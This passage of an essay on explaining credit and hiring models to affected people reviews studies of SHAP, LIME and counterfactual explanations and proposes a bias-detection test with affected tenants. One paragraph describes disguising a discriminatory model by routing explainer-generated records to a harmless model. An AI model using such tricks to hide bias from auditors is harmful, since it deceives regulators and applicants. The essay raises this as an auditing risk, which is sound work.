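These are poor results, especially since the questions directed people to the relevant features. For example, the data scientists had to describe the relationship between age and income, where the model's predictions jumped at exactly 38. They did better on broader questions, with ten of the eleven realising that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work well today.

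Two of the planted faults, the duplicate column and the arbitrary ranges, also distort attributions.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, few of whom could accurately describe what the charts showed. Respondents leaned towards releasing the model even when they had noticed something suspicious about it or when the researchers had manipulated the explanations to make no sense. More experienced respondents did this less often.

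None of this concerned unfair treatment, and because all eleven people in the test worked with faulty data, we can't learn about false alarms from it. But the test weakens the usual reason for leaving attributions to developers, which is that decision subjects wouldn't know how to read them.

### When race is on the list

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 lay readers, all American crowd workers, to judge predictions made from the COMPAS data about whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Half the workers saw a model that counted being Black as a sign of higher risk. The other half saw a model trained on data adjusted to remove most of this effect. Each worker judged six defendants. For two of them, changing the defendant's race would have reversed the first model's prediction.

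The workers rated predictions as less fair when race made the difference, and the first model as less fair than the adjusted one. So lay readers can detect unfair treatment to some extent, but how well these workers did depended on the explanation they were given. Some saw rows of plus and minus signs showing how strongly the model weighted each feature, which is close to a global attribution. Others read a sentence saying, for instance, that the software would have made the opposite prediction about this man if he had been white. Workers who read the sentences were significantly better at telling the cases where race made the difference from those where it didn't.

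This isn't surprising, because a reader who has only the signs must work out whether the defendant was close enough to the threshold for his race to matter, whereas the sentence gives her the answer. The result supports Dhar and colleagues' advice to give decision subjects counterfactuals, but only for models that use race openly. If a lender's model uses length of tenancy as a proxy for race, the counterfactual will show an applicant that two more years at her address would have got her the loan, without any mention of race.

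About a third of the workers thought considering race when predicting crime was fair, or were neutral. They rated the first model no less fair than the adjusted one, though they may have understood the explanations well. A fairness rating therefore depends on both what a reader has noticed and what she considers wrong, and a clearer attribution can only help her notice more.

The experiment also made unfair cases much more common than they are in the data. Race decided the prediction for only 23 of about 1,000 defendants, because it mattered only very near the threshold. A reader with the rates from the table above (80% hits and 70% false alarms) would correctly object to about 18 of those 23 predictions and wrongly object to nearly 700 others.

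### When the bias works through a proxy

American law forbids lenders to base loan decisions on gender, so a model that uses a hidden proxy is a more realistic test than one that uses gender directly. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) took records of real small loans from the website Prosper, invented a gender for each borrower and built a bias against women into the data. Some of their 350 participants worked with a model that used gender, and the others with one that used the borrower's university and marked down graduates of women's colleges such as Bryn Mawr. All played the lender and predicted whether ten applicants would repay on time. Some also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed to the model's prediction.

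Seeing the chart lowered participants' rating of the model's fairness by 0.89 on a five-point scale when the chart included gender, but made no significant difference when it included the university. Some participants who saw a women's college count against an applicant assumed it was a bad college. One wrote that the applicant "didn't go to a good college".

The charts also made participants' own decisions less fair. They approved fewer women when they had a chart, by about 13 percentage points in the gender version and 7 in the university version. In the gender version, they did so despite becoming more critical of the model. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the predictions instead of challenging them. Even after learning about the bias, one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

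After the first ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told participants that the model had approved women at about 65% of the rate for men. They also showed some of them which colleges mostly women attend. People who had the charts and both facts rated the university model 0.66 points less fair than before and approved about 10 percentage points more women. But this only offset the harm the charts had done, and their decisions were not significantly fairer than those of people who received neither charts nor facts.

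What the readers of the university chart lacked was a fact about the world, and more precise attributions would not have supplied it.

Some people, such as Bryn Mawr graduates, would already know that Bryn Mawr is a women's college. But that knowledge might not be enough on its own. One participant thought it was a women's college and worried about discrimination, but couldn't tell from the chart whether the model was biased. The participant would also have needed to see how the model treated other colleges.

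Goyal and colleagues found almost no relationship between whether participants were men and how they rated the models (a correlation of 0.045). This counts against the idea that women in general are better at noticing a bias against women, at least when they play the lender and have nothing at stake. It is much weaker evidence about people with the relevant knowledge, since most women didn't go to a women's college. Every model in the experiment was biased, so we can't measure how often participants would see bias in a fair model.

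### The same mistakes with different words

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, kept the model's errors the same and changed only the explanation. They trained two models to guess from a short online biography whether someone was a professor or a teacher. One relied on words such as "faculty" and "phd", and the other on gendered words such as "husband". They chose 14 biographies for which both models gave the same answers. Eight answers were right, and six were wrong in ways that followed gender stereotypes, with three female professors labelled as teachers and three male teachers labelled as professors.

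Six hundred lay participants saw these answers and made their own guesses, earning a small bonus for each correct one. A third saw highlighting on the words that LIME rated most important to the first model, a third saw the same for the second model, and a third saw no highlighting.

| Highlighted words | Fairness rating (1 to 5) | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the job | 3.53 | 57% |
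| Related to gender | 2.54 | 58% |
| None | not asked | 59% |

Participants rated one model a full point fairer than the other, although both made the same mistakes about the same people. The highlighting didn't help them find those mistakes. The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance, and the models alone would have scored 57%.

People who thought the model was unfair overruled it more often, in 52% of cases at the lowest fairness rating compared with 31% at the highest. But they overruled its correct answers as well as its mistakes. The University of Texas's summary (Gallaga, in *When Should Humans Override AI?*) says that highlighting gender made people 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the model, but that these decisions were no more accurate. As in the d′ example, hits and false alarms rose together.

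The gendered highlights did spread the errors more evenly between women and men. Without highlights, participants mistook female professors for teachers 19 percentage points more often than male professors. The gendered highlights cut this gap to about 10 points, partly by leading participants to mistake more male professors for teachers.

The low rating was understandable, because the questions were about the model's procedure and one of the models relied on gendered words, which many people would call unfair whatever the results. An attribution can expose that reliance, but it couldn't show readers which women the model had got wrong.

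The higher rating is more worrying, because a list of relevant-looking words reassured people about a model whose errors were just as stereotyped. A lender that can choose among several defensible attributions could pick the most reassuring one to reduce complaints. It could also cheat by disguising a discriminatory model. Popoola and Sheppard cite demonstrations in which researchers made such models look fair when explained with SHAP and LIME. These methods create impossible combinations of features when they fill in hidden inputs. In one trick, a filter detects these artificial records and sends them to a harmless model, while real applicants go to the one that discriminates.

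Familiarity with AI may make people easier to reassure. In a small pilot, *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), participants who knew more about AI rated automated decisions as fairer (a correlation of 0.35) and more trustworthy (0.48). We can't tell whether these participants understood the system better or were just less critical. Goyal and colleagues similarly found that people who trusted AI in general rated the university model as fairer, even though it was biased.

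The explanations in all these experiments were charts, plus and minus signs, highlighted words, or sentences from a template. A lender could now have a language model write the explanation and answer the applicant's questions. This might help applicants recognize proxies, because a language model can tell them that Bryn Mawr is a women's college. It could also write a persuasive justification for a biased score, although some of Goyal and colleagues' participants invented such justifications on their own.

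### What people ask when they choose the questions

In the experiments above, researchers decided what each explanation would contain. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) instead let people ask the questions. They interviewed 24 people who knew little about AI. Half discussed an algorithm for predicting job-seekers' chances of finding work, commissioned but never deployed by the Austrian employment service. The other half discussed a wristband that monitors older people and raises an alarm if they fall. Fifteen participants were people such systems might affect, mainly job-seekers and pensioners, and the other nine were job counsellors, carers or doctors.

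Participants imagined they were voting on whether to adopt the system. They could ask a researcher anything for 15 minutes, then had another 15 minutes with a list of questions compiled from AI developers and designers. Schmude and colleagues sorted the questions into four categories and published them as the "XAI Novice Question Bank".

| Category | Questions | What people wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
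| Context | 69 | Why anyone wants the system, who is responsible for it, whether it is right to use it |
| Usage | 89 | How it works in practice, what it costs, how someone can correct a mistake |
| Data | 43 | Where the data came from, whether it is accurate and safe |
| Specifications | 187 | What the system can do, which features it uses, what mistakes it makes |

Only 31 of these 388 questions (8%) were about features, the only thing a feature attribution covers. Another 51 were about errors, limitations and reliability. The share of technical questions would probably have been smaller without the developers' list, since participants asked many of the questions about specifications, and most of those about data, only after reading it.

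What people asked depended a lot on the kind of system. All but three of the questions about features concerned the employment algorithm, and people asked most of them before they saw the list. People discussing the wristband were more likely to ask whether you can shower with it. Someone whom the employment algorithm might score lower because of her age or nationality wants to know what goes into the score.

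Participants who thought a system was risky tended to ask about the intentions behind it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked. One job-seeker wanted to know if there was a right of appeal. A carer asked what use it was to know whether a patient had been at the fridge at three o'clock, and later cast the only vote against the wristband. Both questions, like the Amsterdam council's objections, were about whether the system should exist in that form, and a ranking of features would not have answered them.

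The answers made nine people more confident in their vote. But six said they understood the system less well than before, and fewer said they understood it better. "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it," one job-seeker said. This may well have been progress, but a researcher who judged explanations by whether people felt they understood the system would have counted it as a failure.

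Some participants wanted to know what other people thought of the system, and one asked the researcher, "Would you have said yes to this system?" Like the Nigerian currency dealers who asked who had built their app, this participant was relying on trust, so how useful the answer is depends on who gives it.

These people were voting on a system in general, not contesting a decision. An applicant who had been refused would probably ask more about features and less about how the agency planned to introduce the software. But she would also want to know how to get a mistake corrected, which she couldn't learn from a lender that sent her only a list of attributions.

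### Readers who can't see the chart

Attributions are usually presented as charts, which are no use to someone who can't read them. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies from 2019 to 2024 that tested explanations on users. SHAP appeared in 33 and LIME in 30. Three studies discussed accessibility, mostly the use of colours that colour-blind people can distinguish. Only one included participants who reported a visual impairment, and it gave few details about how it took this into account.

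SHAP software typically draws bar charts and summary plots. A screen reader, which reads text aloud, can't convey these unless somebody has described them in text. Even then, a blind person comparing twenty features has to remember each number as she hears it, while a sighted person can compare the bars at a glance.

Most people would agree that blind readers have an epistemic advantage in judging whether a chart works with a screen reader. They find out within seconds, while a sighted developer may never try it. Once a blind reader reports a fault, the developer can fix it right away.

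Peixoto and colleagues designed a prototype for an imaginary traffic manager with sight loss, a persona they created with experts from the Canadian National Institute for the Blind. They assessed it with experts and in a design session with people who have sight loss. The preliminary findings suggest that simple explanations are easier to follow without sight than detailed ones, and that designers should offer more than one format. But the traffic manager uses the system at work, and a blind applicant trying to find out why a lender refused her has different needs, which the prototype wasn't designed to meet.

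Balagopalan and colleagues found that explanations with fewer features became less accurate for some groups than for others. If a lender gave sighted applicants the full chart and blind applicants three spoken reasons, the blind applicants could get a less faithful account of the same model. It would be safer to give everyone the same short version and make the full list available as text.

### Who took part

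None of the three experiments on lay readers recruited people because the model put them at risk. Schoeffer and colleagues balanced men and women, but the participants judged strangers' biographies, so the women's own job prospects didn't depend on the result. Dodge and colleagues found that participants' race had no significant effect on their ratings, but 79% of the participants were white. That left about 34 others, or roughly four in each of the eight versions of the experiment, which is too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

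Schmude and colleagues recruited people such systems would affect, as did Peixoto and colleagues for their design session. They studied what these people wanted to know and what they could follow, but not whether they could spot a biased model. Kaur and colleagues tested whether professionals could spot faults in the data.

None of these studies compares how often affected people and developers detect bias in the same model. The experiments therefore support neither Huang and colleagues' claim that technical experts can't reliably find bias by themselves nor the common assumption that decision subjects would do worse. Goyal and colleagues came closest, because their university model contained a bias that some people could recognise from their own lives. To make the comparison, they would have had to show the model to both graduates of women's colleges and people who build credit models, and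 include some fair models as well.

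## Who should be consulted, and how can an explanation be tested with them?

Researchers who want to compare affected people with developers must first decide which affected people to invite. If a lender's model disadvantages the tenants of one housing estate, the researchers could ask fifty randomly chosen tenants, the tenants' association, or the one tenant who already sits on the lender's customer panel. These people may well disagree, and philosophers dispute which of them speaks for the group.

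### Who carries a group's standpoint?

*Duboisian leadership through standpoint epistemology* (Bright, 2024) gives the most democratic answer. It defines a group's standpoint on a question as whatever would win a majority vote among all the marginalised people the question affects. Bright draws on W.E.B. Du Bois, the American sociologist and civil rights leader, who rejected "car window sociology", or forming opinions about a neighbourhood while driving through it. On Bright's view, a leader should act like a good union representative, who finds out what the members think and argues for it.

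Bright also thinks that outsiders should often defer to the majority view, and bases this on Condorcet's jury theorem, a result from the eighteenth century. Suppose that $n$ people, an odd number, vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has a probability $p$ of being right. The probability that the majority is right is

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 11 people is right 75% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 people is right about 98% of the time. If each person is right 40% of the time, those figures fall to 25% and 2%. Adding voters therefore makes a group more reliable on questions its members tend to get right and less reliable on questions they tend to get wrong.

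Tenants could probably judge whether the lender has refused most of their neighbours. They would be worse at judging whether the model uses their postcode or length of tenancy, because they can't see inside it. The theorem also assumes that votes are independent, which they won't be if everyone has heard the same rumour.

Bright's account drops the achievement thesis, according to which people have to work for a standpoint. Bright worries that theorists will decide in advance what the marginalised must believe, so that achieving a standpoint means coming to "agree with what people with humanities Ph.Ds already think". Marginalised people who disagree would then lose their say.

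Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, defends the thesis with two objections to Bright. The first is that marginalised people absorb bad ideas like everyone else, including prejudices about themselves and other marginalised groups. If most tenants blamed the refusals on the estate's newest immigrants, Bright's leader would have to represent that view. The second is that a poll of a group's beliefs doesn't show where those beliefs came from. For example, tenants may believe that a short lease shows a person is unreliable because they have heard it for years.

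Milanovich answers the charge that a standpoint is a fixed party line by arguing that a group never finishes achieving a standpoint. Members can always revise their analysis, and an analysis that doesn't fit their experience has failed on evidential grounds. This answers that charge, but it doesn't help a researcher tell a standpoint from a party line, because Milanovich leaves the standard mostly to each community. One practical sign might be whether a group can name a belief it gave up when the evidence went against it.

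Milanovich is more helpful on what a standpoint adds. In an example of Toole's, Elsabeth, a student who uses a wheelchair, fills in her college's accessibility survey. Milanovich thinks Elsabeth can report the missing door buttons from experience alone. Working with others might lead her to ask about the buses as well, or to notice that trans students also need safe, accessible bathrooms. If this is right, an auditor can get a list of faults by asking individuals, but needs an organised group to find out how the faults are connected.

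Social locations also don't have to match demographic categories. Milanovich's examples include people who work overnight, who face much the same obstacles in Seattle as in Kansas City, whatever their race or gender. A lender could look for applicants whose overtime makes their income seem unstable, though no form includes a question about this.

### Who gets into the room

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò accepts the basic ideas of standpoint theory but distrusts how people apply them. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, he describes a journalist, Helen, who offered to hand over a story because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black". Táíwò is Black, but he is also a professor and didn't grow up in the kind of poor, redlined neighbourhood she had in mind. He writes that if he had, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone together.

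Members of a marginalised group who are present when decisions are made tend to differ from those who aren't, often in wealth and education. Deferring to those present therefore gives more power to the group's most advantaged members, which Táíwò calls elite capture. For example, a tenant who can join a lender's customer panel because she has free evenings, a good internet connection and the confidence to question a bank may have a very different credit file from her neighbours.

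Táíwò would rather build new rooms, and gives the example of Flint, Michigan. The city changed its water source in April 2014, and within a month residents reported discoloured water with an alarming smell. The state's environmental department, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe. It later reported a lead level within the federal limit by leaving out two contaminated samples. Residents gave their neighbours sampling kits and worked with outside scientists who had laboratories, and the results discredited the official report.

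The residents could tell that something was wrong with the water, but they needed a laboratory to prove that it contained lead. Tenants who suspect that something is wrong with a credit model also need a test to prove it, but only the lender can run one.

### Listening without deferring

Some writers call for deference. *Epistemic Solidarity and Deference* (2024), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, quotes an advocate for autistic people who says, about setting policy, that anyone acting on a population's behalf has an "obligation to defer to the leadership of the people who are directly affected". But a group can have the right to decide what others do in its name without knowing why a model refused its members.

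Tilton argues that deference on questions of knowledge can become an excuse. Her example is the philosopher Kate Manne, who set out in a book on misogyny to explain how society keeps all women in their place, but concentrated on straight, white women. Manne wrote that her privileged position would inevitably lead her to make a mess of writing about other women, but Tilton thinks she could have learned about them.

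Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, distinguish two reasons for deferring to others. Most of us defer to climate scientists because we don't have time to learn what they know, although we could. "Pure" deference is for truths we couldn't reach however hard we worked. Tilton and Toole deny that knowledge of oppression is out of reach in this way. They add that people who defer by habit never learn to probe evidence or ask critical questions, and conclude that standpoint theory calls for including marginalised people in an inquiry. A developer who implements whatever the tenants' association asks for won't learn to recognise similar problems in later cases.

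Cardiff University's post on inquiry takes a similar position. It distinguishes choosing a question, investigating it and closing it, and focuses on the investigation. At that stage, it advises seeking evidence from oppressed people more often than from others, without deferring to them completely. A reply to a reader adds that people who have escaped a disadvantage can be good informants if they found a way around it. A tenant who got her loan on the second attempt, after writing her flat number differently, may know more about the fault than twenty neighbours who gave up.

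### Three ways to recruit

Each of these positions suggests a different rule for choosing participants.

| Rule | Whose view it fits | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of affected people | Bright | Finding out what most of the group wants and how common a problem is | Rare faults get outvoted |
| Organised group | Milanovich | Finding patterns by comparing cases | Members may share a mistaken explanation, or be better off than the rest |
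| Trained mixed panel | Táíwò, Tilton and Toole | Tracing a pattern to its cause | It costs more, and the experts may dominate |

A random sample of 100 tenants would estimate how all tenants would vote to within about ten percentage points, but it is worse at catching rare faults. If the credit bureau has mixed up the records of one tenant in a hundred, the sample has a 63% chance of including at least one affected tenant. Even then, a researcher who takes a vote will lose that tenant's answer. So researchers who use a random sample to look for faults should ask open questions and keep every answer.

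When a group is organised, Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend partnering with community leaders, civil society organisations and advocacy groups. Táíwò's warning about elite capture applies to these organisations too. A researcher can check for it by comparing their members' incomes, tenancies and refusals with those of the whole estate.

A mixed panel would bring together tenants, a debt adviser and model developers, and train all of them. The tenants would learn what a baseline is, and the developers would read refusal letters and go through an application with someone who expects to be refused. Milanovich thinks that an assistant who moves around the college with Elsabeth every day would gradually come to share much of her social location, because the same doors would stop both of them. Developers won't come to share the tenants' social location in an afternoon, but they may notice that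 the application form has no box for an informal sublet.

The rules can also work in sequence. An organised group could suggest what might be wrong, a mixed panel could investigate, and a random sample could then show how many people have the problem.

### From a suspicion to a report

Suppose the tenants' association agrees to help. To avoid losing what people know, the researcher should first ask each tenant alone what happened, what she thinks went wrong and how she knows. Then the tenants meet, compare answers and add to the list of suspected problems, but they should not be able to remove any by vote. Fazelpour and Fleisher point out that people's judgements are often less useful than their reasons, which show whether five people have five sources of evidence or one. They also cite research in which people prepared better when they expected disagreement.

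Next, the researcher turns the suspicions into technical choices.

| What tenants suspect | What it changes in the report |
|---|---|
| "They refuse everyone here" | Baseline: compare with all applicants as well as with neighbours |
| "They count a short lease against us, but our landlord offers nothing else" | Grouping: separate six-month tenants from people who have just bought a home |
| "Where I live counts several times over" | Grouping: give postcode, council district and length of tenancy one combined value |
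| "My benefits came late, so I missed a payment" | Subgroup: report separately on people whose benefits arrived late, which requires recording who they are |
| "Forty of us share one address" | Subgroup: report separately on addresses with many applicants |
| "Nobody should lend this way" | Nothing |

The last complaint is about the lender's policy, so an attribution can't address it. The complaint should go in writing to someone who can change the policy. Otherwise the consultation will cover only complaints that could be fixed in the software, as happened with Amsterdam's welfare model.

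The report should show each number next to the question it answers, so that a reader can tell "compared with all applicants" from "compared with your neighbours". It should also give each subgroup's results and size. The researcher then finalises the list and the report's format before anyone builds the models for the test.

### Planting a bias

To test whether the report helps anyone detect bias, the researcher needs models whose faults are known. A separate team could take old loan records and choose some of the loans that six-month tenants repaid, then relabel them as defaults. A model trained on these records will learn to give such tenants lower scores. For a comparison model, the team relabels the same number of repaid loans at random, which makes that model about as inaccurate without targeting any group. The team also has to check that the first model learned the bias, by comparing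 how the two models score six-month tenants.

The choice of biases could easily decide the result. If all of them came from the tenants' list, the tenants would be tested on their own suspicions, and developers who received the list would know the answers. If the developers chose them all, the test would favour developers. It would be fairer to take some from the tenants' list, some from the lender's records of past faults, and some from documented cases elsewhere. The tenants' list should contain far more suspicions than the team plants, and the tenants who write it should not take the test.

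Each participant then reads reports on biased and comparison models without knowing which is which. For each model, she says whether it treats any group worse than that group's repayment record justifies and, if so, which group. She scores a hit only if she names the group that the team targeted, or a feature that identifies most of its members. If she reports such treatment in a comparison model, it counts as a false alarm.

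The share of biases a group catches and its false alarm rate both matter, and signal detection theory combines them into a measure of sensitivity, d′. If tenants caught 60% of the biases but wrongly flagged 30% of the fair models, and developers caught 40% and wrongly flagged 10%, the tenants would find more biases, but the developers would be better at telling biased models from fair ones (their d′ would be 1.03, against 0.78 for the tenants).

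Real loan records may already contain a bias that nobody planted, so a tenant who accuses a comparison model of bias might be right. The researcher should look into repeated accusations before counting them as false alarms, or use invented records, which are safer to score but contain fewer details that tenants would recognise.

### Four groups to compare

The test needs at least four arms:

- Affected people read the report.
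- Developers read the same report.
- Developers read the report together with the group's written list of suspicions.
- Analysts get no attributions, and compare approvals and defaults across the usual groups, such as age, sex and district.

The analysts are included because an attribution report is worth producing only if it is better than simply counting outcomes. Counting can reveal a bias that an averaged attribution hides, as it did in the simulated hiring system.

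The developers with the list might do better only because any list makes people look harder. To rule this out, some developers should get a list of the same length written by other developers.

To calculate how many people each arm needs, suppose the true detection rates are 40% in one arm and 60% in another. The researcher wants an 80% chance of noticing the difference, with a two-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when no difference exists. The standard formula is

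$$n = \frac{\left[\,1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\,\right]^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.4, $p_2$ is 0.6 and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.5. The numerator is about 3.88 and the denominator is 0.04, so each arm needs 97 people who each judge one biased model. Telling 40% from 50% would take 388 people per arm. If the researcher plans to compare every pair of arms and makes the test stricter to allow for six comparisons, the 97 rises to about 150 people per arm.

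Few lenders could find 97 developers of credit models. Kaur and colleagues watched eleven data scientists. An alternative is to have each person judge several models, although one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of answers from different people. If each participant judges $m$ biased models and her answers have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of judgements must grow by a factor of

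$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If each person judges four biased models and the correlation is 0.2, the factor is 1.6, so each arm needs about 155 judgements, or 39 people. Each person would also judge four comparison models to measure false alarms. Finding 39 people is hard in a small group. If only the forty households that share an address have the problem, nearly every household would have to take part.

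The achievement thesis further increases the number of people the test needs. If a standpoint belongs to people who have reasoned together, a fair test should let them do so. But five tenants who discuss a model and agree on an answer provide one judgement, so an arm would need 97 panels, or 485 people, if each panel judged one biased model. This may be one reason researchers usually test individuals, and so measure what people know from their social location rather than what they could work out as a group.

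### What each result would mean

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Affected people beat developers, but developers with the list catch up | The knowledge can be written down, and developers can learn it |
| Affected people still beat developers who have the list | They notice something that the list doesn't convey, or someone wrote the list badly |
| Developers with the list beat everyone else | Local knowledge and technical skill work best together |
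| Analysts without attributions do best | The lender should collect better data on outcomes before it improves its explanations |
| Affected people have more hits and more false alarms | They may be more suspicious without being more accurate |
| The arms hardly differ | The test found no gain in detection from involving affected people |

If developers with the list do as well as the tenants, Tilton and Toole would be right that outsiders can learn what they need, at least about this model. The lender should still pay tenants to write and update the list, but wouldn't need them to read every report. If the tenants still do better, they should take part in the audit itself.

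If developers with the list did better, that would fit the epistemic diversity thesis that Jeong describes, but it wouldn't show that the tenants are better inquirers in general. To test that, a researcher would have to vary the mix of tenants and developers on equally trained panels.

Even if affected people clearly did better, that wouldn't establish epistemic privilege in Toole's sense, because ordinary experience might explain the result. To find out, the researcher could test whether affected people who belong to the association do better than those who don't. The two groups might differ in other ways, so it would be better still to randomly assign newcomers to several weeks of meetings or to a waiting list.

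The analysts' result also needs care because they can only compare groups recorded in the data. If length of lease isn't recorded, they will miss a bias against six-month tenants. Giving the analysts the tenants' list as well would show whether the list or the attributions made the difference.

### Is the bias in the system or in society?

The team that planted a bias knows where it came from, but if tenants find a real one, somebody has to work out whether the model created it or correctly predicted the effects of an unfair society, because the remedies differ. *From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, 2025) offers a set of questions for this, called the RR-XAI framework.

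RR stands for recognition and redistribution, the political philosopher Nancy Fraser's terms for two kinds of justice. Recognition is about respecting people's identities, and redistribution is about who gets money and resources. Fahimi and colleagues combine Fraser's theory with the mathematician Paola Lopez's classification of biases. Lopez illustrated her classification with the Austrian employment service's job-seeker algorithm.

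| Kind of bias | What it means | Lopez's example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The data misses its target, but not because of social inequality | Using data from before the pandemic to predict chances after it |
| Socio-technical | The data misses its target because of social inequality | Recording only two genders when Austrian law recognises more |
| Societal | The data is accurate, but what it describes is unjust | Predicting lower chances for women because employers hire fewer of them |

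A reader of an explanation first asks whether the system relied on an identity category, such as gender, or on a proxy for one. If it did, she asks whether this misrepresents reality. If it doesn't, the bias is societal and calls for redistribution. If it does, and social inequality is the cause, the bias is socio-technical, and the firm should recognise the mistake and correct the system. Fahimi and colleagues leave purely technical bias out of the framework.

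They illustrate it with two invented letters based on SHAP. In one, a technology company tells an applicant that it rejected her for having less than three years' experience, attending an all-female college and not knowing Java. They classify this as socio-technical bias because the model learned from a history of hiring men. The company could rebalance its data, and the applicant could use the letter to support a discrimination claim, which would shift the burden of proof to the company.

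In the other letter, a bank refuses a woman a loan, citing the age of her oldest account, her four credit cards and her lack of a real estate loan. Women have historically owned less property than men, so the last reason is partly a proxy for gender, but only a reader who knows this history will notice. Fahimi and colleagues call the bias societal because property does indicate financial security and the law allows lenders to consider it. They think the remedy is to change who owns property.

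The distinction matters, but the question about reality is harder to answer than it seems. Fahimi and colleagues compare the hiring model with what anti-discrimination law requires, but the credit model with who actually repays. They concede that one could equally call the hiring bias societal, since the data accurately describes an industry that has hired few women.

It would be clearer to ask three things separately. Are the predictions right for this group? Does the outcome being predicted measure what the decision is supposed to be about? And is it fair to act on the prediction? Suppose the model gives six-month tenants a 20% risk of default. If only 10% of those who got loans defaulted, the model exaggerates their risk, and the lender can correct it. If 20% defaulted, the prediction is accurate for them, and the cause may be that moving twice a year is expensive. (The lender still can't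 tell what the tenants it refused would have done.)

The hospital model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied shows why the question about measurement should be asked separately. Someone who checked only the model's predictions of spending would blame society for the bias. By Lopez's definition the bias is socio-technical, because unequal access to care made spending a poor measure of illness, and the hospital could reduce the bias by predicting something else. Affected people are likely to be most useful on questions about measurement. The woman whose benefits came late can explain that "missed payment" in her file doesn't mean what the lender thinks.

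SHAP can show that gender affected a score, but it also cannot show that the system recognises only two genders. A counterfactual explanation can reveal this, because the only change it can make to a woman's gender is to switch it to male.

Fahimi and colleagues say a finding of societal bias can be a reason not to use the system at all, though a lender might welcome the finding because it seems to put the problem beyond the lender's control. They present two fictional cases and call for studies of whether real firms and applicants could use the framework.

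### What participation costs

Consultation takes time from people who often have little to spare. If 39 tenants each gave four hours to the test, paying them £15 an hour would cost a lender £2,340. A bank can easily pay that, and four hours of unpaid work is a large favour to ask, particularly of people who must describe their debts to the firm that refused them. Unpaid consultation also attracts people who can afford to attend, which makes Táíwò's problem worse. Payment needs care, because extra income can reduce a claimant's benefits.

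Tenants will also disagree, sometimes because their interests differ rather than because some are mistaken. Suppose the lender offers to count rent payments towards the score. This would help a tenant who always pays on time and hurt her neighbour, who is withholding rent until the landlord repairs the heating. More evidence about the model won't settle what the association should say. Bright's majority vote seems better suited to this kind of question than to finding faults, though the lender should also record how the minority would lose out.

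The greatest risk is that firms will ignore the consultations they hold, or hold none. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared what guidance recommends with what AI developers do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, the World Health Organization and Amnesty International. Twenty-six of the organisations wanted participation to give affected communities more power over decisions. Kallina and colleagues then surveyed 130 people who work on AI, asking most questions about one system, and interviewed ten of them.

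| Group | Respondents who said the system affects it | Respondents who involved it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

Loan applicants would usually belong in the upper row, since the lender's staff are the users. Respondents who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group, but 58% had involved typical users. The most common reason for consulting anyone was to understand people's needs (58%). Another 48% wanted to make the product easier to use, and only 11% wanted to give the people affected by the system a say.

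When firms did consult outsiders, they mostly did so late. The usual methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which happen after the main decisions have been made. None of the ten interviewees described working out a system's purpose together with its users or the other people it would affect. One reported pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Kallina and colleagues cite an earlier review of 80 academic projects, which found that most also gave participants no influence over the main objectives.

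The survey probably doesn't represent the industry precisely. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and the interviewees were volunteers who seemed to favour participation. If anything, that makes the low figures more striking.

If a lender consulted the tenants only at the prototype stage, they could say whether the chart was easy to read, but the baseline, the feature groups and the target would already be fixed. To influence those choices, the tenants would need to see the plans before the developers train the model, get a written answer to each suspicion, and be able to take any unanswered suspicion to a regulator.

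Firms would probably consult affected people more often if the law required it. Only 28% of the survey's respondents gave legal requirements as a reason for involving people, but those who did ranked it as their second most important reason. Firms might also do no more than the law required, so if a rule required only a meeting, they might hold one and stop there.
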